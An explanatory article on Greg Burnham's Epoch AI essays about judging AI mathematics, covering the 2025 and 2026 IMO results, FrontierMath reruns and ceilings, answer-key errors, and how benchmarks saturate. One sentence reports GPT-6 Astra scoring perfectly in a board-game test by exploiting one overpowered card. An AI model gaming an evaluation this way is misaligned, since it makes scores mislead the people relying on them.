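# Greg Burnham's essays on AI mathematics and capability trends

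## Greg Burnham's essays and the tests they discuss

Greg Burnham leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. From July 2025 to August 2026, Burnham published a series of essays on how to interpret these scores. Most are about mathematics, where graders can largely agree on what counts as correct and nobody has solved the hardest problems.

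The essays repeatedly discuss how hard it is to tell why a model scores higher than its predecessors. The model may be able to do something new, it may do reliably what earlier models managed one time in ten, or its developer may have trained it on more tasks like those in the test. Anyone forecasting AI would want to know which explanation is right, but can't tell from the score alone.

### The author, the newsletter and the essays

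Epoch AI's undated staff page, *We're a team of scientists investigating the future of AI*, lists Burnham as a senior researcher, and the notes to a podcast it released in May 2026 list Burnham as head of benchmarking. The job involves building tests as well as commenting on them. Burnham reviews every problem that mathematicians contribute to FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved research problems that Epoch launched in January 2026. This work gives Burnham a professional stake in whether benchmarks remain useful. On the podcast, Burnham was hopeful, speaking of "a golden age of benchmarking".

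The essays appeared in Gradient Updates, a newsletter that Epoch AI started in December 2024. In *Announcing Gradient Updates*, Erdil (2024) promised that each issue would cover a single topic and be less formal than a full-length paper. According to a notice on Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* page, posts reflect their authors' views and "are not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole", so the probabilities in the essays are Burnham's own.

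Six essays form the core of the series. In order, with the central claim of each:

- July 2025, just before that year's contest: *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* An AI medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high school students, might mean very little, while one creative solution would mean a lot.
- August 7, 2025: *We didn't learn much from the IMO*. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal scores, but the five problems they solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was too hard to be informative.
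- October 17, 2025: *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Models had between them solved 57% of the problems in Epoch's expert-level benchmark at least once, and Burnham estimated that endless reruns of the same models would stop short of 70%.
- Late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 in November: *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Scores on very different benchmarks rise together as if one general ability drove them, and the main leftover pattern sets Anthropic's Claude models apart, which Burnham took as slight evidence that developers must work for each skill separately.
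- May 5, 2026: *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* The old recipe for a reasoning test (text only, a few hours' work, easy to grade, human experts still ahead) has stopped working, and designers must give up at least one ingredient.
- August 14, 2026: *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. A good benchmark should bear on some large question about AI's impact, such as whether AI can do AI research or come up with new ideas.

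The newsletter archive of Epoch AI lists no later essay by Burnham up to October 9, 2026. Burnham also published elsewhere on Epoch's site, mostly reports on a single model or test. One report, dated October 2025 on Epoch AI's *AI in math* page, found Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think more precise than earlier models and helpful for research, but short on creativity. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists two more, both written with Florian Brand. The first found that the tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, were fairly simple and often depended on ambiguous instructions. The second, from February 2026, concluded that the tasks in benchmarks of economically valuable work were too self-contained to indicate full automation.

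With Benjamin Ou, Burnham also wrote *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), about leading models that showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of the game Earthborne Rangers. In October, however, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. In the reports, as in the essays, Burnham looks at individual tasks and how a model got through them before trusting the total score.

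### Saturation, reasoning models and training

A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score too high for it to distinguish them. Burnham's standard example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from the end of 2023. He said on the Epoch AI podcast that it lasted until winter 2025, which is a long time for a benchmark; the host, Anson Ho, said they usually last a matter of months. GPQA was expensive to make. Several experts reviewed each question, and its authors checked that specialists from other fields found it hard.

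Many tests stopped being useful sooner because of the arrival of reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Burnham recalled that some supposedly hard math benchmarks were saturated as soon as OpenAI released o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures from about that time, with the caution that tasks whose results are harder to check may not have seen the same speedup.

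The caution follows from how the training works. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, something grades each attempt, and training makes the kind of reasoning behind the successful attempts more likely. This takes an enormous number of grades, so grading has to be quick and easy. A program can grade a short final answer by comparing it with the stored solution. On the AIME, a US contest, every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. But a proof for the IMO runs to pages and takes experts hours to grade, as an AI researcher pointed out in a statement that the blogger Simon Willison reproduced.

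Proofs also can't be checked against an ordinary answer key. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have hardly a line in common, and a single bad step can invalidate an otherwise sound argument. Training on short answers does little to prevent such errors, because a correct number reached by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. As a result, language models in mid-2025 were much better at finding answers than at proving them. Google's AlphaProof avoided this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can verify each step, but this approach limited it to mathematics.

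A model's training distribution is the range of tasks and material that its training covered. A new contest problem of a familiar type lies inside it, even if the model has never seen that exact problem, but a problem that calls for an unfamiliar kind of argument may lie outside. In the July 2025 preview, Burnham asked how far AI systems can generalize beyond this range, and reasoned that the further they can, the more likely AI-driven breakthroughs become in every field. This is hard to test because outsiders cannot see exactly what the training covered. Burnham acknowledged in the essay on Claudiness that "we don't know what they saw in training".

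### The IMO and the USAMO

The IMO lasts two days. On each day contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, usually one easy, one medium and one hard. Most high school students could not solve even the easy ones. Countries send up to six contestants, who work alone. Expert graders mark each solution from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42 points, and give partial credit sparingly.

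Contestants are graded on their proofs. Some problems ask for a number or a formula, but a contestant who finds it without proving it correct gets at most 1 of the 7 points. On the 2024 paper, most contestants solved Problems 1 and 4, about a third got full credit on Problems 2 and 5, and very few solved Problem 3 or Problem 6. Burnham traced the difficulty of the harder problems to abstraction (deriving general truths about the objects in the problem), creativity (coming up with something new instead of directly applying known background) and depth (the number of steps). The distinction among these matters for AI because a program can sometimes make up for a missing idea with a lot of calculation, and a correct proof found that way still gets 7 points.

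About 8% of contestants get gold medals, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze. In three of the ten years before 2025, full credit on four problems was enough for gold, and in the other seven it took five. The cutoffs depend only on the contestants' scores. If the problems in some year are hard for teenagers and easy for software, an AI system can reach gold without doing anything new, and in a year with the opposite mix a better system might miss it. Burnham called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason.

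The USAMO is a US national contest with the same format as the IMO and comparable difficulty, though the hardest IMO problems are sometimes a bit harder than their USAMO counterparts. Its results help select the US team for the IMO. Burnham mainly uses it as a baseline. MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, gave the 2025 USAMO to publicly available models, sampled four attempts at each problem and had human graders mark them. The best models could solve Problems 1 and 4 and, in Burnham's reading, got occasional points on the rest by luck. New contests are useful for such comparisons because their problems did not exist when developers trained the models, so the models cannot simply recall a published solution.

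### FrontierMath

Epoch instead commissioned its own unseen problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a benchmark of hundreds of unpublished problems, developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Most would take a specialist hours or days to solve. None of the six models tested solved more than 2%. By March 2026 the record on the main set was 50%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

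The problems fall into four tiers of rising difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, the current version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which form the base set, and 43 exceptionally hard ones in Tier 4. Epoch has published twelve of these problems as samples and normally reports scores on the rest, which are private.

A model taking FrontierMath can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. A program checks the answer and gives 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody grades the reasoning, so a model could do well on the test while still writing poor proofs. In this respect FrontierMath is closer to the AIME than to the IMO, despite its advanced content.

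FrontierMath answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and reviewers check that the chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics is below 1%. Burnham's October 2025 essay depends on the answers being hard to guess, since it counts a problem as within reach if any model has solved it even once. On a multiple-choice test with four options, ten random guesses per question would include the right answer about 94% of the time, so the same count would be useless. Even with a 1% chance per guess, 32 guesses per problem would succeed on more than a quarter of the problems. The method works because a typical FrontierMath answer is far harder to guess than the 1% limit requires.

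Errors in the problems are a more serious worry. At launch, a second round of reviews on a sample found mistakes in about one problem in 20. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 others, which together made up 42% of the 350 then in the benchmark. Burnham's 2025 figures come from the older version, in which a wrong answer key could make a problem look unsolved when a model had solved it.

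OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, the benchmark on which Burnham compares the company's models with others. When FrontierMath launched, OpenAI owned 300 of the questions and had access to their statements and solutions, except for 50 solutions that were to be held back for independent testing. Epoch discloses the arrangement and keeps the right to publish its own evaluations.

The 2025 scores in these essays are now out of date. In mid-2025, public models could solve two of six USAMO problems. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had scored 95% on that year's paper, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a challenge in which AI systems had solved more than half of ten research-level questions a month earlier. In May 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, as Quanta Magazine's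 *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. In September, Burnham and Epoch's Tom Adamczewski announced a new benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were still open in August.

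## What the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad showed about AI

### Judging a result by its proofs

When Burnham wrote the July 2025 preview, no AI system had reached a gold-medal score at the IMO. He advised readers to consider which problems a system had solved and what its proofs looked like, not just whether it had won a medal. Because a system can use calculation in place of creativity, only the proof can show whether it had a new idea.

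A year earlier, at the 2024 IMO, Google's AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and a companion geometry program, AlphaGeometry2, solved problem 4. Solving four of the six problems amounted to a silver medal, although the programs took days and contestants had hours. The impressive result was problem 6, which asks for a proof that any function with a certain property also has another. People usually build up general facts about such functions, perhaps starting with the fact that different inputs always give different outputs. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long case-by-case proof. Lean guarantees its correctness, but the proof resembles none of the seven solutions in the official grading guide. Burnham thought most mathematicians would consider this kind of brute-force solution a dead end for more interesting problems.

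AlphaProof failed on P3 and P5. Both are combinatorics problems, which involve counting and arranging things and tend to have unusual set-ups and require little background knowledge. Burnham saw no way to solve either by brute force. The failure on P5 is more telling because experts consider P5 easier than P6. OpenAI's language model o4-mini-high also failed P5 in all 100 of Burnham's runs.

Burnham also warned about geometry and obscure knowledge. Language models tend to turn a geometry problem into coordinates and work through pages of equations, a method that works but is too slow for most contestants. They have also been trained on far more mathematics than any teenager has read. On P3 of the 2025 USAMO, several connected the problem to Gabriel graphs, a specialist topic, though this did not help them enough. If such a connection did lead to a solution, the solution would be legitimate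 but would be weaker evidence of the model's ability to come up with ideas.

### The July 2025 odds

In the preview for Epoch AI, Burnham gave four probabilities:

- 70% that AlphaProof would win gold, almost entirely through brute-force solutions in a year with at most one hard combinatorics problem.
- 5% that AlphaProof would show impressive creativity.
- 60% that at least one language model, most likely Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, "gets 3 IMO problems, and thus either a bronze or silver medal".
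- 5% that a language model would either give a qualitatively creative solution or solve P3 or P6.

The AlphaProof odds applied only if Google released results for the system. Burnham had heard little about it for a year and thought Google might stay silent, or publish only if the result was good. In the latter case, 70% was probably too low, but Burnham admitted not knowing how to adjust for this.

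### Five problems out of six

OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores within days of the contest. Each company's experimental language model solved P1 to P5 and failed on P6, scoring 35 of 42 points. According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in the online discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, its model worked within the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and three former IMO medalists graded the proofs. Google entered an advanced version of Deep Think, which wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the same time limit, and official IMO coordinators graded them. Five human contestants earned full marks, hence the SpaceDaily headline *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025).

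Burnham's August essay for Epoch AI put the result down largely to the choice of problems. The argument relies on the MOHS ratings of Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. As Evan Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, explains, 5 means very easy by IMO standards, 25 is medium, 40 is hard, and 50 is "brutal", with perhaps five solvers or fewer in the whole contest. The 2025 problems were unusually lopsided:

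| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Burnham's view of the AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Lots of algebra in place of one geometric insight |
| P2 | Geometry | 20 | Ground through it |
| P3 | Number theory | 25 | Straightforward, like human solutions |
| P4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward, like human solutions |
| P5 | Algebra | 15 | Straightforward, like human solutions |
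| P6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Wrong answer, no proof |

From 2000 to 2024, only the 2001 contest had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only 2007 and 2020 had a problem rated 50. A contest like this can show only that a system's ability lies somewhere in the wide range between medium and brutal. Burnham would have learned more from a problem rated 35 or 40 that needed a real idea.

The ratings are one person's opinion, and Chen tells readers not to take them seriously. But the contestants' scores support the main point. In ilreb's Hacker News thread *Maxproof* (2026), a commenter quotes a blogger who checked the official averages and found that 2025's P3 was by far the easiest P3 or P6 since 2000. The blogger also found that the most common score that year was 35 points, which 46 contestants received, so many of the best teenagers got stuck where the AI systems did.

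Burnham then compared the five solved problems with what AI could already do. In May 2025, Google had announced that Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30, harder than any problem the new models solved in July. Burnham had written in March that o3-mini, an ordinary public model, seemed close to solving that problem. The contest also could not show whether language models had caught up with AlphaProof, which solved the 2024 P6, rated 40, because none of the 2025 problems were rated between 25 and 50.

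Public models had also done fairly well on the 2025 paper. *MathArena* (2025) puts the top scores at slightly under 40% of the points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved P3 in at least one of four attempts and got substantial partial credit on P4 and P5. For each attempt, the model wrote 32 solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human graders. *MathArena* reports that this helped significantly. Burnham took this as a sign that more computing at test time, without any new kind of training, could take existing models much of the way to a gold-medal score.

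### What P1 and P3 required

P1 is the easiest of the six problems for people, but no public model solved it in MathArena's tests. The solver must cover a triangle of grid points with n different lines. The points are all those (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. A line is "sunny" if it is not parallel to any side of the triangle, and the solver must find how many of the lines can be sunny.

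For n of 4 or more, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. The triangle's edge has 3(n − 1) points, and a line that does not run along a side can hit at most two of them. So n such lines cover at most 2n edge points, which is too few when n is greater than 3. Removing the side line, which is never sunny, leaves a triangle one size smaller, with one line fewer and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this reduces every larger case to n = 3, where one can check by hand that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

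The reference solution that Burnham quotes from Chen handles the repeated removal in one sentence, because a reader can see that the smaller triangle has the same shape. Google's and OpenAI's models proved the same step in paragraphs of algebra. Burnham thought they lacked spatial intuition and had needed more computing time to find a way around. He had noticed the same weakness shortly before in a report on the mathematical abilities of xAI's Grok 4. Algebra got the models past a problem that had stopped the public ones, but this doesn't suggest they had gained spatial intuition.

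P3 was the hardest problem the models solved. It concerns functions f from positive integers to positive integers such that f(a) always divides b^a − f(b)^f(a), whatever a and b are. The task is to find the smallest constant c such that f(n) is never more than c times n. Because the condition holds for every a and b, a contestant can simply substitute useful values:

1. Setting b = a shows that f(n) divides n^n.
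2. Substituting primes shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p.
3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). By step 1, r also divides n. Setting a = n and b = r then makes r a divisor of r^n − 1, which is impossible. So f(n) must be a power of 2.
4. It follows that f(n) = 1 for odd n. For even n, setting b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3^n − 1, and the largest power of 2 dividing that number is four times the largest one dividing n. So f(n) is at most 4n.
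5. An example with f(4) = 16 shows that the limit can be reached, so c = 4.

OpenAI's proof uses almost exactly the argument in step 3, written in clipped half-sentences. Burnham found the logic entirely human and saw little significance in the odd style. Carrying out the argument without a mistake takes care, but each substitution is a natural one to try.

No language model found the answer to P6, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles needed on a 2025 by 2025 grid to leave exactly one uncovered square in every row and column. The obvious guess is 4048, but the minimum is 2112. A full solution also requires a proof that no smaller number works. Burnham thought the problem required abstraction, creativity and depth all at once, so the models' failure ruled out little except extremely fast progress.

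### Scoring the forecasts

The August essay does not compare the July odds with the results. Neither AlphaProof forecast can be checked, because Google released no result for the system. The 70% forecast has some indirect support, because a model from the company Harmonic that also writes formal proofs solved the same five problems. The 2025 exam also fitted Burnham's scenario, because it had only one hard combinatorics problem.

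The 60% forecast came true if "gets 3" means at least three, though it understated the result. It was wrong if "gets 3" means exactly three, as the mention of a bronze or silver medal suggests.

Burnham gave a 5% chance to a language model solving P3 or P6, and this technically happened when two language models solved P3. The miss was bigger than it may look, because solving five of the six problems requires solving P3 or P6, so his forecast implied at most a 5% chance of a language model solving five. The preview mentioned that a language model might win a gold medal, but gave no separate probability for it.

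In Burnham's defense, P3 was unusually easy, and none of the proofs looked creative. But easy problems in the hard slots aren't that rare. By Chen's ratings, 6 of the 25 contests from 2000 to 2024 had a P3 or P6 rated 30 or lower, and Burnham already knew that Deep Think had solved a problem at that level. Solving one such problem doesn't guarantee solving the next, but 5% looks too low given the information available in July. 5% would have been a better forecast if the prediction had only required a creative solution, without the clause about problem numbers.

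### The case that the medals were informative

The models each had a single submission per problem and made no serious mistake on five of them. Even if a model had an 80% chance on each, it would get all five right only about a third of the time. So the results suggest much better reliability than Deep Think's single success in May, or public models that got partial credit and sometimes found a full proof in four attempts. (Running the same model many times is another way to measure this.)

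Burnham agreed with this part. The August essay calls natural-language proofs a "sweet spot" for testing reliability, because only people can check them, but those people agree on the standards. If models can learn to meet such standards, they might also do so in other fields where people can recognize good work. A skeptic in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* replied that a program can in principle check a proof once it is translated into a formal language, so success in mathematics may not carry over to work that has no such check. This is a fair objection to generalizing the result to other fields, but the models were still more reliable at proofs than their predecessors.

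The winning systems also weren't the kind Burnham had expected. In July, he thought a gold medal would come from a specialized program writing formal proofs, with language models well behind. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose training methods and nothing specific to the IMO. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* calls this the most impressive part of OpenAI's result. Google had a weaker claim to generality because it gave its model past solutions and hints. Burnham also cited a UCLA professor who reported a gold-level result from the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only a system of repeated prompts and no additional training, though he noted that nobody had independently verified it. If the result holds up, the companies' new training methods may have mattered less than the companies suggested.

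Many forecasters were surprised as well. In the same discussion, one participant said a prediction market had put the chance of an AI gold medal at about 40% shortly before the announcement, down from around 85% earlier in the year. Another thought the result had been obvious to anyone paying attention. The market did not distinguish between language models and systems like AlphaProof, so its traders may have thought a gold medal for a language model was even less likely.

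The essay's title, *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, therefore slightly overstates the case. Burnham has good evidence that the contest revealed no new mathematical ability, and it got stronger when the public version of Deep Think failed the 2024 P5 in all six of Burnham's attempts. (That version, which Burnham's October report also found short on creativity, was not the one that won gold.) But forecasters also want to know about jumps in reliability, and Burnham had not predicted one this large.

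### Perfect scores in 2026

At the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai, AI systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the RedNote app, each solved all six problems and scored 42 out of 42, AFP reported in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human help and that the IMO organizers graded the solutions.

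Xiaohongshu entered a language model, dots-note-3.0, while Huawei used an agent built for contests, which could call on programs for symbolic calculation and geometry (钟, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). Huawei's score is therefore weaker evidence about general models.

Other models soon matched them. The investor Deedy Das reported perfect scores from four more systems, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI. Anthropic gave more detail about its own test of Claude Opus 5, which had no tools and wrote four solutions to each problem. A panel of three other AI models accepted all 24 solutions. Human experts then graded one per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each full marks. These results are better evidence of reliability than the single submissions of 2025, although Anthropic ran the test itself.

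The 2026 exam also separated strong systems from weak ones much better than the 2025 exam did. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* lists the model GLM 5.2 with full marks on P1, P4 and P5 and no points on P2, P3 and P6. The median contestant got 1 point on P2 and none on P3 or P6.

P3 in particular looks closer to what Burnham had hoped for in 2025. Two players, Liu and Xiang, share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. The problem is to find how much Liu can be sure of getting, which is 2^n / (2^(n+1) − 1), or two thirds of the stick when each player has one mark. Liu gets it by marking pieces that are each twice as long as the last.

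The harder part is to show that Xiang can always hold Liu to that share. Chen (2026), in *IMO 2026 Solution Notes*, proves this by considering all 2^(n+1) groups that can be formed from Liu's n + 1 pieces. Their total lengths all lie between 0 and 1, so two groups must have almost the same total. Xiang can then cut the pieces in those groups to match each other in pairs, which leaves Liu with only a tiny lead. Chen also gives an example with five marks where a natural plan fails. In that plan, which Chen lists as a common mistake, Xiang either halves the longest piece at each step or cuts it to match the second longest.

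So a contestant who "just does what's obvious", as Burnham said of the 2025 P3, may well go wrong on this problem. Solving it is better evidence of creativity than anything the models did in 2025, but Burnham's method still requires someone to read the proofs. Chen's notes cover only human solutions, and AFP and Anthropic report scores and testing conditions without describing how the models solved P3 or P6. The models may have found the idea about groups of pieces, or they may have reached a solution by a longer, more laborious route, as AlphaProof did in 2024.

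## Benchmark saturation: how much is within reach and what to test next

### Running GPT-5 on the same problems 32 times

A FrontierMath score normally comes from one attempt at each problem. In the October 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Burnham instead counted the problems that any model had solved on any attempt. If a model solves a problem in one try out of thirty, later models will probably solve it more often, so the count gives some idea of where single-attempt scores are heading.

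Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Some earlier evidence suggested that it grows in proportion to log(N), so each doubling of N adds the same number of percentage points. Logarithms have no upper limit, so if the pattern held, GPT-5 would solve all of FrontierMath given enough attempts. Saturation would already be foreseeable, even though the best single run had scored only 29%.

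To find out, Burnham did 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

| Attempts (N) | GPT-5 pass@N | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent pass@N | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
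| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | | |

With logarithmic growth, each doubling of attempts would add the same number of points. GPT-5's gain instead shrank by about one point with each doubling. If that continued, going to 64 attempts would add about half a point and further attempts would add nothing. Burnham allowed for gains continuing somewhat longer and guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50%.

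As a check, Burnham drew ten problems at random from those no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none. Burnham concluded that there was no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 could solve with 100 more tries.

The check can't rule out problems that GPT-5 solves very rarely, as Burnham acknowledged with an example. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time. It would need about 709 tries for a 50% chance of solving the problem, and Burnham would still count such a problem as within reach. But each of the ten problems received only 132 tries, which would give GPT-5 about a 12% chance of solving a problem like this. Even if all ten were of this kind, there would be a more than 25% chance that GPT-5 solved none of them.

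The curve might also keep rising forever, but extremely slowly. In addition, Burnham had run GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting instead of the high one because of a software bug. The medium setting scored 25% in Epoch's usual test and the high setting scored 27%, so the high setting might level off a few points higher.

### The estimated ceiling of 70%

Burnham then pooled all 127 FrontierMath runs that Epoch had, from six groups. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Of these, 140 had been solved by at least two groups, which suggested that models from different companies can mostly solve the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs added only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it was the only system with web search and some FrontierMath problems depend on obscure results.

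Burnham estimated how far the pooled figure could rise if Epoch kept rerunning the same models:

1. The models had already solved 57%.
2. Extending the two curves in the table gives about 1 more point for GPT-5 and 6 for ChatGPT Agent. If none of these problems overlap, the total is 64%.
3. Burnham had no good way to extrapolate for the other models, so he assumed another 6 points, as for ChatGPT Agent. That makes 70%.
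4. If 10% of the problems are faulty, the remaining 20% are probably out of reach.

The third step is a guess, as Burnham acknowledged. Assuming no overlap is the cautious choice for someone arguing that a ceiling exists, because it raises the estimated ceiling.

The allowance for faulty problems was much too small, though it had looked generous when Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. In June, Epoch corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, about 43%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A model will rarely match a wrong answer by accident, so the faults were probably concentrated among the 125 problems that no model had solved, and the estimate that 20% were out of reach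 is unreliable.

### More reliable or more capable?

Burnham also proposed a way to interpret future scores. Epoch had projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1 to 3 in the first half of 2026. Burnham found this believable because a model that became reliable on the problems already solved would get most of the way there. Once a model reached 70%, Burnham wanted to check whether the gain came from problems that earlier models had solved at least once, which would only show better reliability, or included many that no model had solved before, which would be a meaningful advance in capability.

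These are some of the main scores from Epoch's records:

| Date | Model | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 (corrected version) | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% |

The forecast of 70% came true on the corrected version of the benchmark, which Epoch AI released on June 12 along with Claude Fable 5's scores. The record on the old version was 50% in March. The corrections raised scores across the board, so the 37-point rise to Fable 5's 87% in June overstates how much the models improved. A model can probably now beat 87%, since GPT-6 Astra set a record in September on Epoch AI's combined score for math benchmarks.

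Burnham's test gives no clear answer for Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was below the 57% that models had already solved collectively, so better reliability could explain its whole score. It can't explain Fable 5's score, because Fable 5 solved about 248 of the 285 private problems, at least 83 more than all models together had solved in October 2025. But Epoch had corrected 123 problems in the meantime, and all 83 could be among them.

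The evidence from Tier 4 is better. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that models had solved 13 of the 48 private problems at least once before GPT-5.2 Pro's record run. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and 4 new ones, for a total of 15. The best earlier run had solved 9, so new problems accounted for four of the six it gained. OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark doesn't seem to have helped, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI couldn't.

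GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18 problems, only one of them new. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, it apparently solved the new one using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about, which let it skip much of the intended work. This complicates Burnham's test, because a new solution may come from a good literature search, which is a useful skill but a different one from mathematical reasoning.

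By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once. Fable 5 scored 88% in June, or about 36 of the 41 private problems that remained. At least 16 of these were therefore newly solved since March, and Epoch had corrected only 12 problems in the tier. So at least four of the newly solved problems had not been corrected, which is a small number but one that better answer keys can't explain.

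### Four ways to make a harder test

In the May 2026 essay for Epoch AI, published a month before Fable 5's scores came out, Burnham called all four ways of departing from the old recipe for reasoning benchmarks "far from saturated". The essay has examples for each constraint that designers could drop:

- **Text only.** Epoch's staff bought a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled the parts and asked models which step of the manual first used each one. The top models got about 40% right. From informal trials, Burnham thought people could do the task in well under half an hour.
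- **Short tasks.** Older tests of long tasks filled a model's input with data and asked it to keep track of everything. On one of these, GraphWalks, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored under 40%. Burnham thought this kind of test might be nearly used up and suggested long series of card games or very large software projects instead.
- **Easy grading.** Epoch researcher Anson Ho picked three tasks from Epoch's own work, including writing a publishable article about a dataset. He spent 30 to 60 minutes per task trying to get AI agents to do them, as he describes on Epoch AI's site, and they failed at all three.
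- **Human superiority.** PostTrainBench measures how well AI systems can train other models. The top score was 51.1%, and Burnham saw no reason to stop there or at the level of human experts. Unsolved math problems are another option, provided a program can check the solutions.

Burnham recommended relying on people who already judge hard-to-grade work, as the IMO graders did in 2025. An AI system could submit a paper to a machine learning conference or enter a short-story contest. He was less enthusiastic about having one AI model judge another's work, though detailed scoring rubrics seemed workable to him.

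Burnham also considered trick questions as a cheaper alternative. GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question from GSM8K, an old set of school math problems, and some models, asked how to get a car cleaned at a nearby car wash, advised walking there. Such questions can counter claims that AI is infallible. But they were getting harder to find, and Burnham expected models to catch most such mistakes during longer tasks.

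The new tests take more time and money to create than the old ones, and models may still saturate them before they're finished. Tom Adamczewski, a colleague of Burnham's, saw this happen with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Models saturated many of the early tasks during development. To limit the risk, Burnham suggested publishing a few hard tasks first and building the rest only if models fail those.

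### What a saturated benchmark can still show

The two discussed these problems in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast that Epoch AI released on May 1, 2026. Burnham argued that "a saturated benchmark is not a problem". Even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

Adamczewski was more worried about a "benchmark-reality gap". In 2020, Adamczewski would have expected an AI that could answer half of the GPQA science questions to affect the economy and society far more than such models did. That expectation was partly due to naivety about the benchmark. But Adamczewski thinks the same thing keeps happening, and that long, messy work may be inherently difficult to capture in a benchmark.

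Burnham replied that people expect too much from benchmarks. A high score on GPQA shows that a model can answer self-contained questions of that kind, and the benchmark was never meant to show how much this would help a working scientist. Burnham made the same point about GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. The models receive all the documents they need and usually have to produce only one document, so a high score means only that people can hand over tasks of this kind.

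This is a sound rule for reading a score, but Adamczewski pointed out that nobody can say exactly which tasks are similar enough to those in the benchmark, and that people will generalize further anyway. Burnham had conceded something close to this when he said that recent coding agents were useful well beyond the published test tasks, perhaps because companies had trained them on many more tasks than outsiders could see.

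### How long the new tests lasted

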